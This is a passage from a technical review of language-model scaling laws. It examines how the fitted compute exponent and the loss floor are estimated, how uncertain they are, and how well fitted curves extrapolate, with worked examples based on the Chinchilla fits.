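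| Liu and Gore | Theory | 1/6 | 64 | 6.0 |

### How measurement choices affect the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the parameters of the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper can be counted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. Refitting the formula with each count did not meaningfully change any of the five constants. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same number, α hardly changed, because A can absorb the factor. Adding the same number to every count changed α much more, because it alters the counts for small models by a greater proportion than those for large ones.

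Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters in the model counts moved α from 0.199 to 0.481. With β held at 0.366, the halving factor would range from 216 to 28. The largest subtraction is an extreme test because it removes nearly all of the smallest model's 42 million parameters. Still, a study of small models can get a misleading γ from a counting rule that would make no difference at larger sizes.

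How thoroughly models are tuned can affect a fitted scaling law more than how their parameters are counted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They tried six ways of counting parameters, and all gave reasonable results. But when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law appeared but was imprecise, and an accurate one took 256. Good settings were also harder to find for small models. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

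Poor tuning tends to raise the losses of small models more than those of large ones, which makes the curve steeper and can make γ look too high. This may partly explain why Porian and colleagues' tuned experiments gave a lower γ than the Chinchilla data. Careful tuning does not remove sampling error, though. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

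The fitting method also matters. One popular method, which Hoffmann and colleagues also used, is to train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give a biased answer when α and β differ, even with noise-free data. On published data for Meta's Llama 3 models, the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest Llama 3 model, that error would waste 6.5% of the compute.

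The parabola method estimates the best split but not γ, so a study that uses only this method cannot provide a halving factor. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting all five constants directly, and describe a simple way to do it. For any chosen α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of those three, and the computer has to search over only α and β.

### How an error in γ grows

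A 60% error in the number of tokens wastes a few percent of the compute. A modest error in γ has far larger consequences, because it applies again at every halving. Since each halving takes 0.301/γ orders of magnitude more compute, a small error δ in γ changes the answer for n halvings by about

0.301·n·δ/γ²

orders of magnitude.

If γ is 1/6, halving the remaining loss gap takes 64 times as much compute. The factor is 113 if γ is 0.02 lower and 41 if it is 0.02 higher, so the estimates for one halving differ by less than a factor of three. Ten halvings, which would shrink the gap about a thousandfold, take 18.1 orders of magnitude more compute in the central case, 20.5 with the lower exponent and 16.1 with the higher one. The lower exponent therefore requires about 290 times as much compute as the central estimate, and the higher one about 1/86 as much. Closing 90% of the gap is a shorter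 extrapolation, so its range is narrower, from 5.4 to 6.8 orders of magnitude.

An error of 0.02 in γ is quite possible. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard errors for α and β imply a standard error for γ of about 0.007 if the errors in α and β are independent, but it could be as high as 0.010 if they move together. An error of 0.02 is two to three times that size, but these standard errors cover only random variation among the runs. Switching between the Chinchilla formula and a neural network changes γ by nearly 0.02 on the same data.

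A sensible central value is 1/6, with a range of 0.15 to 0.20. This value lies between the results of the two best analyses of the Chinchilla data, 0.16 and 0.178, and is also Liu and Gore's theoretical value. The range allows for about two standard errors around 0.178 and for a γ somewhat below the neural network's estimate. With an exponent of 0.15, halving the gap takes 102 times as much compute, and closing 90% of it takes 6.7 orders of magnitude more. With 0.20, the figures are 32 times and 5 orders of magnitude. The floor should come from the same fit as the exponent, because Porian and colleagues' three fits show that a change in one can offset a change in the other.

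Nearly all the evidence for this range comes from one set of training runs, so the calculation is worth repeating with γ = 0.10, where closing 90% of the gap takes 10 orders of magnitude more compute. Someone who argues that closing the gap is affordable should show that the argument still works at 0.10, and someone who argues the opposite should use 0.20, since any lower exponent would only strengthen the case.

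## Estimating the floor

A training run yields only a total loss, so researchers estimate the floor E as the constant that remains when they extend the fitted curve to unlimited compute. Because no real run comes close to that limit, a range of floors can fit the same data, each with a different exponent.

### Two floors for the same measurements

In this invented example, a team trains four compute-optimal models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Two fits to the models' losses have the form L = E + K·C^(−γ), where C is compute relative to the smallest run. Fit A has E = 1.8, K = 1.2 and γ = 0.150. Fit B has E = 1.6, K = 1.39 and γ = 0.118.

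| Compute (relative) | Measured loss (nats) | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.995 | 3.000 | 2.990 |
| 10 | 2.654 | 2.650 | 2.659 |
| 100 | 2.404 | 2.401 | 2.407 |
| 1,000 | 2.220 | 2.226 | 2.215 |

Both curves pass within 0.006 nats of every measurement, but they imply very different amounts of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could recover the Chinchilla losses only to within about 0.01 nats, so data of that quality could hardly distinguish the two curves.

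| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the largest model (nats) | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Compute to halve the gap | 102× | 356× |
| Orders of magnitude to close 90% of the gap | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Orders of magnitude to reach a gap of 0.05 nats | 6.2 | 9.2 |

A lower floor increases the compute required because it leaves more loss to remove and makes the line for the gap shallower, which lowers the exponent. Reaching a gap of 0.05 nats takes about 1,000 times as much compute under fit B as under fit A.

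The same trade-off appears in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on images and text. It had six points per system, spread over about one order of magnitude of compute. Lowering the assumed floor lowered every fitted exponent, but comparisons between exponents were more stable. With the floor cut to 5% of its fitted value, one system's exponent for image-and-text data (0.144) was still about twice its exponent for text (0.073). A poor estimate of the floor may do little harm when the aim is to rank exponents, but it can badly distort an estimate of the compute needed to close the loss gap.

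### Leaving the floor out

Omitting E amounts to setting it to zero. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size, with and without a floor, for six models from Pythia, an openly released family trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. They expect that the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language is too low because that fit also omitted the floor.

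These exponents describe model size, so they correspond to α, not γ. If omitting the floor halved both α and β, γ would also halve and the halving factor would be squared, for example from 49 to about 2,400.

Plotting the gap also requires an estimate of the floor, E. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that researchers often don't have a sufficiently accurate value of E until they have fitted the whole curve.

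The same paper's separate data curves, one for each model size, have the form

L = E_N + B_N/D^(β_N)

On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, these one-dimensional fits had a mean squared error of 7.76 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the Chinchilla formula. Typical errors were therefore about 0.009 and 0.022 nats, respectively. The one-dimensional fits did better partly because they have many more constants to adjust, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge.

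A closer fit of this kind does not give a better estimate of the floor, because E_N is the loss at which a model of fixed size levels off, and it still includes the model-size penalty. Estimating E requires extrapolating further, to unlimited N. For educational web pages, Barkeshli and colleagues used the smallest constant in any of their one-dimensional fits, 3.18 nats, as a rough estimate of the entropy. But the Chinchilla formula, fitted to their two-layer models of the same kind of text, had a lower floor of 2.80 nats.

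### Chinchilla's gap under two fits

The effect on a real model is easy to calculate for Chinchilla, where N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the two penalties are

A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4/4,868 = 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7/2,517 = 0.163

and the gap is their sum, 0.247 nats before rounding. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula has E = 1.817, A = 477.8, B = 2,143.6, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, almost the same as Besiroglu and colleagues' values. It gives

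A/N^α = 477.8/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.347 = 477.8/5,798 = 0.082

B/D^β = 2,143.6/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.367 = 2,143.6/28,683 = 0.075

for a gap of 0.157 nats.

If a developer uses 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1,000^γ. With the published exponents, γ is 0.154 and the gap becomes 0.247 × 0.346 = 0.085 nats. With the refit, γ is 0.178 and the gap becomes 0.157 × 0.292 = 0.046 nats.

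| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (nats) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's gap | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Gap at 1,000 times the compute | 0.085 | 0.046 |
| Predicted loss at 1,000 times the compute | 1.775 | 1.863 |

This calculation treats Chinchilla as compute-optimal. Under the published formula, it should have had fewer parameters and been trained on more tokens, but correcting for that would lower its gap by less than 0.01 nats.

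The two fits have almost the same model-size penalty, but they divide the remaining loss differently between a data penalty that more text would remove and a permanent floor. The published fit has a large data penalty that shrinks slowly and a low floor, while the refit has a smaller penalty that shrinks faster and a higher floor, the same trade-off as in the invented example. A developer who trusted the published curve would expect to need another 58 times the compute to reach the refit's final gap of 0.046 nats.

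The refit matches the data much better, so 0.157 is the more credible gap, but it is not precise. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five runs they had excluded, the floor rose to 1.89, which puts Chinchilla's gap at about 0.12. Rounding also affects the published gap, which is 0.23 instead of 0.25 with Hoffmann and colleagues' less rounded exponents.

A model with a loss below 1.817 nats on the same test text, with the same tokenizer, would rule out the refit's higher floor. The published curve falls below that loss at about 75 times Chinchilla's compute, or 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No measured loss could similarly rule out a floor that is too low.

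### How the formula affects the floor

Both Chinchilla fits use the same formula, and changing the formula can move the floor much further. *Skaling* reports fits of the Chinchilla formula and a modified version, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, to 134 new training configurations of up to 4.9 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 1.75 nats, and the modified formula gave 1.14. A model with a loss of 2 nats on that text would therefore have a gap of 0.25 nats under the Chinchilla formula and 0.86 under the modified one. The fitted exponents imply a γ of about 0.16 and a halving factor of 72 for the Chinchilla formula, compared with 0.105 and about 740 for the modified one.

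The modified formula predicted the loss of the largest held-out runs with an average error of 0.7%, down from 5.2%. This is good evidence for its predictions of the total loss, but weaker evidence for its estimate of the floor. On another dataset, Farseer, the same formula gave a floor of almost zero (0.03, down from 0.45), which *Skaling* does not take literally. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss but not how much of it was constant.

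A fit can produce a nonzero floor even when the true floor is zero. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) simulated error curves that eventually fall to zero but do not follow an exact power law. The simulations covered about as wide a range of resources as a typical published curve. When a power law plus a constant was fitted to them, the constant made up anywhere from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the simulated curve. The constant's median share for 117 published curves was 96%. Those published curves relate error to quantities such as running time and energy as well as compute, so the figures do not carry over directly to language-model loss.

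Ignatov compares the problem to one in medical statistics. If doctors follow patients for only five years, they cannot tell from survival data alone which are cured and which will relapse in the tenth year. Similarly, researchers cannot tell from a training study how much of the loss is permanent and how much would disappear at a much larger scale.

### What the floor depends on

Even a perfect fit would give the floor for only one corpus, one context length and one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) avoids the dependence on the tokenizer by measuring loss per byte, which is about one character of English. Its best estimate of the floor for recent web pages is 0.317 nats per byte. In the paper's sample, tokens average 4.70 bytes for Pythia and 4.92 bytes for Delphi, another model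 family, so the same floor is 1.49 nats per token for Pythia and 1.56 for Delphi. The 0.07-nat difference is larger than the 0.046-nat gap that the refit predicts at 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

The choice of corpus also matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested five models on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, and on pages collected in August 2026 and cleaned in a similar way. Every model's loss was 0.065 to 0.084 nats per byte higher on C4. The two corpora's floors need not differ by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

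Duplicates lower the floor because a model can predict text it has seen before almost perfectly. A test set full of cookie notices that appear on thousands of websites, for example, has less uncertainty per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used recent pages, and only one page per group of related websites, to reduce overlap with the models' training data. They note that older quotations and standard text may still overlap.

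A model limited to 2,000 tokens of context may have a higher floor than one that can use more. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss per character of four models given increasing amounts of preceding text. On C4, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry, the loss was higher but seemed to level off.

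### Estimates of the entropy of text

An independent estimate of the entropy would remove the need to extrapolate. The mathematician Claude Shannon made the first such estimate in 1951 by asking people to guess the next character of a printed text. Their success rate suggested an entropy of about 1 bit per character, or 0.69 nats. For a token of 4.7 characters, that is 3.3 nats.

Current models predict text much better than the people in Shannon's experiment did. The best model in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte on recent web pages. The comparison is rough because Shannon used different text and an alphabet of only 27 characters. Still, human guesses give only an upper bound on the entropy, since a better guesser might produce a lower estimate.

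Shannon believed that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a continuing decline, with the uncertainty per character falling roughly as one over the square root of the context length. Under this hypothesis, a hundredfold increase in context would cut the uncertainty tenfold, and the uncertainty would approach zero with unlimited context. A weaker version allows the decline to end at a positive value.

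Scheibner and colleagues found that entropy keeps declining far beyond 100 characters of context, as Hilberg expected, but much more slowly than short-context data would suggest. Their results are consistent both with entropy eventually reaching zero and with it leveling off beyond 10,000 characters. Estimating the entropy at unlimited context, like estimating E, therefore depends on a part of a curve that nobody has measured. Even if Hilberg was right, the floor for any fixed context length could be well above zero.

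Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, estimated the entropy of fiction in two ways. First, they measured the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit. It was 2.56 nats per token, which they consider consistent with Shannon's figure. Second, they calculated an entropy from the way stories divide into parts. In their theory, a text splits at random into at most four chunks, and each chunk splits again, down to single tokens. The entropy of the possible ways to divide a text is about 2.5 nats per token.

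The agreement between the two figures does not establish where the floor is. The Llama figure is a model's loss, so it includes that model's gap above the floor, and a better model would lower it. The theoretical figure depends on the maximum number of chunks, and the best value varies by genre, from two or three for children's stories to six for modern poetry. The theoretical figure also measures uncertainty about a text's structure, which may differ from uncertainty about its words.

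Another idea is to measure how uncertain a model's own predictions are. Scheibner and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each model's predicted probabilities and found that it closely matched the loss for three of their four models. A perfect predictor would show the same match, but so would a poor one whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that ignores context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. Its average entropy equals its loss, even though it has learned almost none of what it could.

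### The floor of a training method

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, and later papers such as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeat that interpretation. But a fitted E may instead be the lowest loss that one architecture or training method can reach.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares two types of language model with and without a "concept module", an added component meant to make the network easier to interpret. With the module, the fitted floor fell from 1.857 to 1.193 nats for one type and from 2.658 to 1.942 for the other. The entropy of a text cannot depend on which network is predicting it, so at least some of these floors are not the entropy of the text. Either the original networks had higher floors of their own, or the fits are wrong by a large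 amount.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the floor to depend on architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) treats language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, some of which a given architecture may be unable to perform at any size. The loss from those tasks remains as the model grows, so it can become part of the constant in the scaling law, though a different architecture could remove it.

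Limited computing power may also keep the loss of any practical model above the entropy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short secret number into a long string of digits. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the secret number and then predict every remaining digit, so the string has very little entropy per digit. But a good generator's output looks random to anyone with realistic resources. Finzi and colleagues call this apparent randomness time-bounded entropy. Ordinary prose contains few such strings, but the result of a long calculation raises a similar problem, since only a reader who can do the calculation can predict it from the preceding text.

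Barkeshli and colleagues argue that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because no known process generates it with definite probabilities. The entropy of the choice between "coffee" and "tea" after "a cup of" is well defined once someone specifies how often each occurs. But the true probability of a long passage that exists only once depends on which other texts count as having been possible.

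The loss floor of one training method can be the right one for a cost estimate, provided that the developer keeps using that method. Whether a model is an optimal predictor depends on the lower floor that the best possible method would reach. A model could close 99% of the gap to its own method's floor and still be far from optimal.

### Putting a range on the floor

The lowest loss that any model has reached on a text is an upper limit on the text's entropy. A lower limit is harder to find. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted 28 sets of models from five families, assuming that all shared one floor. They tried a series of candidate floors, refitted the remaining constants for each, and kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the lowest. The floors they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached a loss of 0.334, which lowers the upper end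 of the range to that value.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's gap (nats per byte) | Gap per 4.7-byte token (nats) | Gap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 (lowest retained) | 0.074 | 0.35 | 22% |
| 0.317 (best fit) | 0.016 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 0.334 (highest possible) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These floors fit the data almost equally well, but they imply that anywhere from none to more than a fifth of the model's loss is above the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the range as a sensitivity test, not a confidence interval, because it leaves out other sources of error, such as the choice of formula.

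The same procedure works for compute. A researcher can fix E at several values, refit K and γ for each, discard the values that fit clearly worse, and calculate the compute required for each remaining pair of E and γ. Varying E while holding γ fixed would understate the uncertainty. In the invented example, combining fit A's exponent of 0.150 with fit B's gap of 0.62 nats for the largest model would imply that reducing the gap to 0.05 nats takes 7.3 orders of magnitude more compute, while fit B's own exponent gives 9.2.

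## Testing whether the fitted curve holds beyond its data

Two curves with different floors and exponents can fit the same training runs equally well but predict different losses for larger runs. Researchers can choose between them by fitting each curve to small runs, predicting the losses of larger runs left out of the fit (held-out runs), and comparing the predictions with the measurements. Such tests reasonably support extrapolating over one or two orders of magnitude of compute, but closing 90% of the gap takes about six orders of magnitude.

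### Measuring the error in the gap

Papers usually report prediction errors as a percentage of the total loss. Most of that loss is the floor, so a small percentage error in the loss can be a large percentage error in the gap. In the refit of the Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974 nats and its gap is 0.157 nats. A 1% error in the loss is about 0.02 nats, or 13% of the gap. Because compute varies as the gap to the power −1/γ, a 13% error in the gap changes the estimated compute by a factor of about two. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the same formula predicts a gap of 0.046 nats. A 1% error in the loss is then 40% of the gap and changes the estimate almost sevenfold.

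A test should subtract the estimated loss floor from both the predicted and the measured loss, then compare the logarithms of the remainders. The floor has to be fitted to the small runs alone, because including the large runs would use the data the test is meant to predict. It also helps to repeat the comparison with several plausible floors and different cut-offs between small and large runs. Errors that fall on both sides of the prediction are probably noise. If the measured losses move further above the prediction as compute grows, the real curve is shallower than the fitted one.

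A close fit inside the data does not guarantee good predictions outside it. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss within the fitted range, but its predictions for *Skaling*'s three largest held-out runs were off by 5.2% on average. Those runs used about ten times the compute of any other run in the study. When the fit used only the smallest models and the shortest runs, the average error on the same three runs rose to 14.6%.

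A simpler formula can do better if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. On the Farseer models, *Skaling* fitted a loss floor plus a single power of compute separately at each ratio, leaving out the eight runs that used the most compute. Near the optimal ratio, this predicted the held-out losses to within 0.77% on average, compared with 3.47% for a Chinchilla formula fitted to all the ratios together. This gives some support to the form gap = K·C^(−γ), at least for short extrapolations. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a comparison of extrapolation methods, found that the Chinchilla formula predicted loss better than a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, but it was no better at predicting the best model size.

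### Four causes of a bend

Large runs may do worse than predicted because the loss is approaching its floor, the exponent has changed, one resource is in short supply, or the runs are poorly tuned. Worse results alone therefore don't show that the exponent has changed.

| Cause | How it appears | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The total loss flattens, but the gap follows a straight line on logarithmic axes | Subtract the floor, or compare successive drops in loss |
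| Break in the exponent | No single floor straightens the line over the whole range | See whether the bend survives more parameters, more varied data and better tuning |
| Shortage of parameters or data | The loss levels off above the floor | Add the scarce resource and see whether the loss returns to the line |
| Poor tuning at scale | Large runs lie above the line even though they have enough parameters and data | Retune the largest runs |

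Comparing successive drops in loss avoids having to estimate the floor. If the loss is E + K·C^(−γ), the drop from one run to another with ten times the compute is

L(C) − L(10C) = K·C^(−γ)·(1 − 10^(−γ))

and E cancels. Each drop should therefore be 10^(−γ) times the one before. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, use this kind of differencing to get the floor out of the way before fitting an exponent.

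The four invented losses that two different floors fitted equally well were 2.995, 2.654, 2.404 and 2.220 nats. The successive drops are 0.341, 0.250 and 0.184. The ratios of each drop to the one before it are 0.733 and 0.736, which correspond to exponents of 0.135 and 0.133. These are nearly equal, so there is no sign of a break. But if the second loss had been 0.006 nats higher, the exponents would have been 0.117 and 0.143, and the curve would have seemed to steepen. Checking for a break this way therefore requires very precise losses or a wide range of compute.

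A shortage of data can look like a higher loss floor. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, distinguish the number of different training examples from the total number that a model processes, counting repeats. Their formula includes an overfitting term, which grows with model size and shrinks as the number of different examples rises. Under this formula, the loss on a fixed dataset can fall only to an effective floor above the true one, and models beyond a certain size do worse even with unlimited compute. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the best network for the full set of 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters. Adding new examples would lower the effective floor, so a developer who mistook that floor for the entropy of the text would stop too early.

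Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because researchers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance clearly suffered when the schedule for lowering the learning rate was more than 25% longer than the run. Such mistakes bend the curve only if they get worse with scale, as they may when a team chooses its settings on small models and keeps them for large ones. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that bad batch sizes and learning rates raised the loss from the start of training and did not cause a gradual slowdown. This is evidence against poor tuning as the usual cause of a slowdown, but tuning could still be the cause in a particular set of large runs.

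### Predictions over a thousandfold range of compute

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the Chinchilla formula on the data it was made for. When they fitted it to all the recovered fixed-compute runs, it described them well, including the largest. They then refitted it to only the lower-compute runs. The largest held-out run used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in this fit, and the predictions for the held-out runs were noticeably worse.

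Because those runs cover a limited range, Li and Maddison also trained their own models of up to 2 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one, the Noisy Quadratic System. The table gives typical errors in the total loss, calculated as the square root of the mean squared errors they report.

| Models | Compute gap | Chinchilla formula, fitted runs | Chinchilla formula, held-out runs | Noisy Quadratic System, fitted runs | Noisy Quadratic System, held-out runs |
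|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-like, web text | 1,024× | 1.4% | 9.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-like, web text | 64× | 1.7% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Llama-like, news text | 6× | under 1% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The Chinchilla formula fitted the runs used for fitting more closely than the Noisy Quadratic System did every time, but it predicted the held-out runs less well. In the Pythia-like series, the two formulas predicted about equally well up to about 20 times the compute of the largest fitted run, but Chinchilla's predictions worsened quickly from about 100 times. The Noisy Quadratic System had similar errors on fitted and held-out runs. In a further test, its predictions stayed accurate until the largest held-out run had 4,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

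These errors are still large relative to the gap. For a model like Chinchilla, a 4.7% error in the loss would be 0.093 nats, or 59% of the gap in the refit. The new formula predicts total loss better at long range in these experiments, but its predictions are not accurate enough to give a reliable halving factor.

Long-range predictions can be more accurate than this. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-collision data trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then predicted the loss of five later models with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. For every combination of budget and model size in the fit, the team had tried several learning rates and kept the best run, which probably helped. The data were not text, so the result is only weak evidence about the exponent for language.

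### How the Noisy Quadratic System works

The system replaces a language model with a much simpler learning problem, whose loss surface is a bowl with infinitely many directions. Each direction, numbered n, starts with an error of P/n^p, so later directions matter less. A model with N parameters can adjust only the first N directions. At every training step it removes a fraction of the remaining error in each of them, and the fraction is smaller for later directions. Random differences between batches of text push some error back in, and larger batches reduce this noise. After K steps,

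loss = E + Σ(n>N) P/n^p + Σ(n≤N) (P/n^p)·(1 − Q/n^q)^(2K) + batch noise

The first sum is error in directions that the model is too small to adjust, and the second is error that training has not yet removed. The expression has seven constants, plus an eighth that adjusts for layers that rescale the network's internal signals. The Chinchilla formula has five. It approximates the two sums with exponents α = p − 1 and β = (p − 1)/q, and leaves out the batch noise.

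The expression keeps a constant E, so it still has a floor, but the floor is poorly determined. Li and Maddison fitted the system to models trained on the same text with two different optimizers, and got floors of 1.12 and 0.45 nats. The two optimizers might have different floors, but a fit to runs this small could also divide the loss wrongly between the floor and terms that shrink slowly.

The fitted constants also imply a very expensive extrapolation. If the batch size stays fixed and the batch noise is negligible, substituting α and β into the formula for the compute exponent gives

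γ = (p − 1)/(1 + q)

With p = 1.12 and q = 0.59, the values for the lower floor, γ is 0.075 and halving the gap takes roughly 9,700 times the compute. With p = 1.14 and q = 0.70, γ is 0.082 and the halving factor is about 4,500. Both factors are far above the central estimate of 64.

These values are not a good replacement for 1/6. The models saw only 128 tokens of context, used a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens, and in the main experiment all started from the same learning rate, which may have suited some model sizes better than others. Small changes in p also have a large effect. Still, the formula that predicted best over a thousandfold range has a lower floor and a much lower exponent than the Chinchilla fits. This is a further reason to repeat any compute estimate with γ = 0.10.

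### Evidence for curvature and breaks

To show the bend in their curve of lowest loss against compute, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points. The lines gave different predictions for large models. The loss floor alone could explain that difference, but not why the best model size grew more slowly.

Zhao and Ren offer two explanations for a slowdown of that kind. The exponents may drift because the gap is a mixture of terms, or they may only appear to drift because some settings were held fixed across scales. In their uncorrected fit to the recovered Chinchilla runs, the best model size grew as C^0.67, and successive corrections lowered the power to 0.56 and 0.53. The corrected fits reduced the extra loss from badly split budgets at high compute by 57% and 76%.

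Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can represent breaks directly. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the resource, and a is the value y approaches as x grows. The exponent is c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break multiplies the power-law part by another bracket of the same kind.

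In Caballero and colleagues' tests, the formula extrapolated better than four older ones on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image-classification tasks. However, many of these tasks measure how well a model answers questions or labels pictures. Such scores can change abruptly with scale even if the loss improves smoothly, so the tests do not show that breaks in the loss are common. Caballero and colleagues also point out that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve.

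On language-model loss, the broken power law has a poor record. Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute, about a tenth of the total, from five published datasets. They fitted a version with two breaks that combines model size and data into one measure of scale. It did worse than the Chinchilla formula on all five datasets. On the Chinchilla data, the typical errors were 6.7% for the broken power law, 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.8% for their own formula. The broken power law may have done worse because of the combined measure, so this is weak evidence about whether breaks exist.

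More basically, small runs contain almost no information about a break that occurs at higher compute. Suppose γ falls from 1/6 to 1/8, so that c₁ = −1/24, and the break is fairly gradual, with f = 1. A run with a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs would have a gap only 0.4% larger than without the break, a difference of 0.0016 nats if the gap were 0.4 nats.

Chen and colleagues report a more general slowdown, which they call sub-scaling, based on an analysis of over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 5 billion tokens of training described that stage well, but later losses were higher than it predicted, especially for larger models. They attribute the slowdown to dense data, meaning text with so many similar documents that each new one adds little, and to training on far more tokens per parameter than is optimal.

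Both conditions are closer to a resource shortage than to a break in the curve. Redundant text gives the model less useful data than the token count suggests, and a small model trained on very many tokens has too few parameters. Chen and colleagues report a compute exponent that settled at 0.052 for models trained on 50 to 1,700 tokens per parameter, but they fitted it without a floor. The slope of the total loss equals γ multiplied by the gap's share of the loss, so a γ of 1/6 would also give 0.052 if the gap were 31% of the loss.

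A sharper slowdown occurs within individual training runs. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) fitted the one-break formula to loss against training steps for models of 14 to 472 million parameters and for the larger OLMo 1B and 7B. In every run, improvement slowed abruptly after about 4,000 to 6,000 steps. Larger models reached a lower loss before the slowdown and improved faster than smaller ones after it.

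| Model | Loss at the slowdown (nats) | Slope of the total loss afterwards | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144M | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472M | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples, where a change to the model that improves its predictions of some tokens worsens its predictions of others. As training slowed, the individual changes in loss shrank by a factor of about 1.5, while increased cancellation between them cut the overall improvement about tenfold.

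This break occurs in the loss of a single model as it trains for longer. The compute-optimal curve joins the best results of many increasingly large models, and it need not have a break. The finding still matters for how researchers collect data, because a fit that includes losses from before the slowdown would be too steep and would predict faster progress than the run could achieve.

### Why the exponent may drift downward

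A power law may only approximate a sum of several terms that shrink at different rates. These terms could come from the mix of text, since a model may learn the regularities of program code, for example, faster than those of legal writing. The network itself could be another source. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes one part of the loss to a network's limited width and another to its layers, which reduce error by averaging.

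Suppose the gap is a sum of terms gᵢ = Kᵢ·C^(−γᵢ). Its slope at any given compute is

γ(C) = Σ γᵢ·gᵢ / Σ gᵢ

which is the average of the individual exponents, each weighted by its term's share of the gap. As the faster-shrinking terms lose their share, the average moves toward the smallest exponent. Differentiating again shows that γ falls, for each unit of ln C, by the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance is never negative, so the exponent of such a sum can fall or stay constant but never rise.

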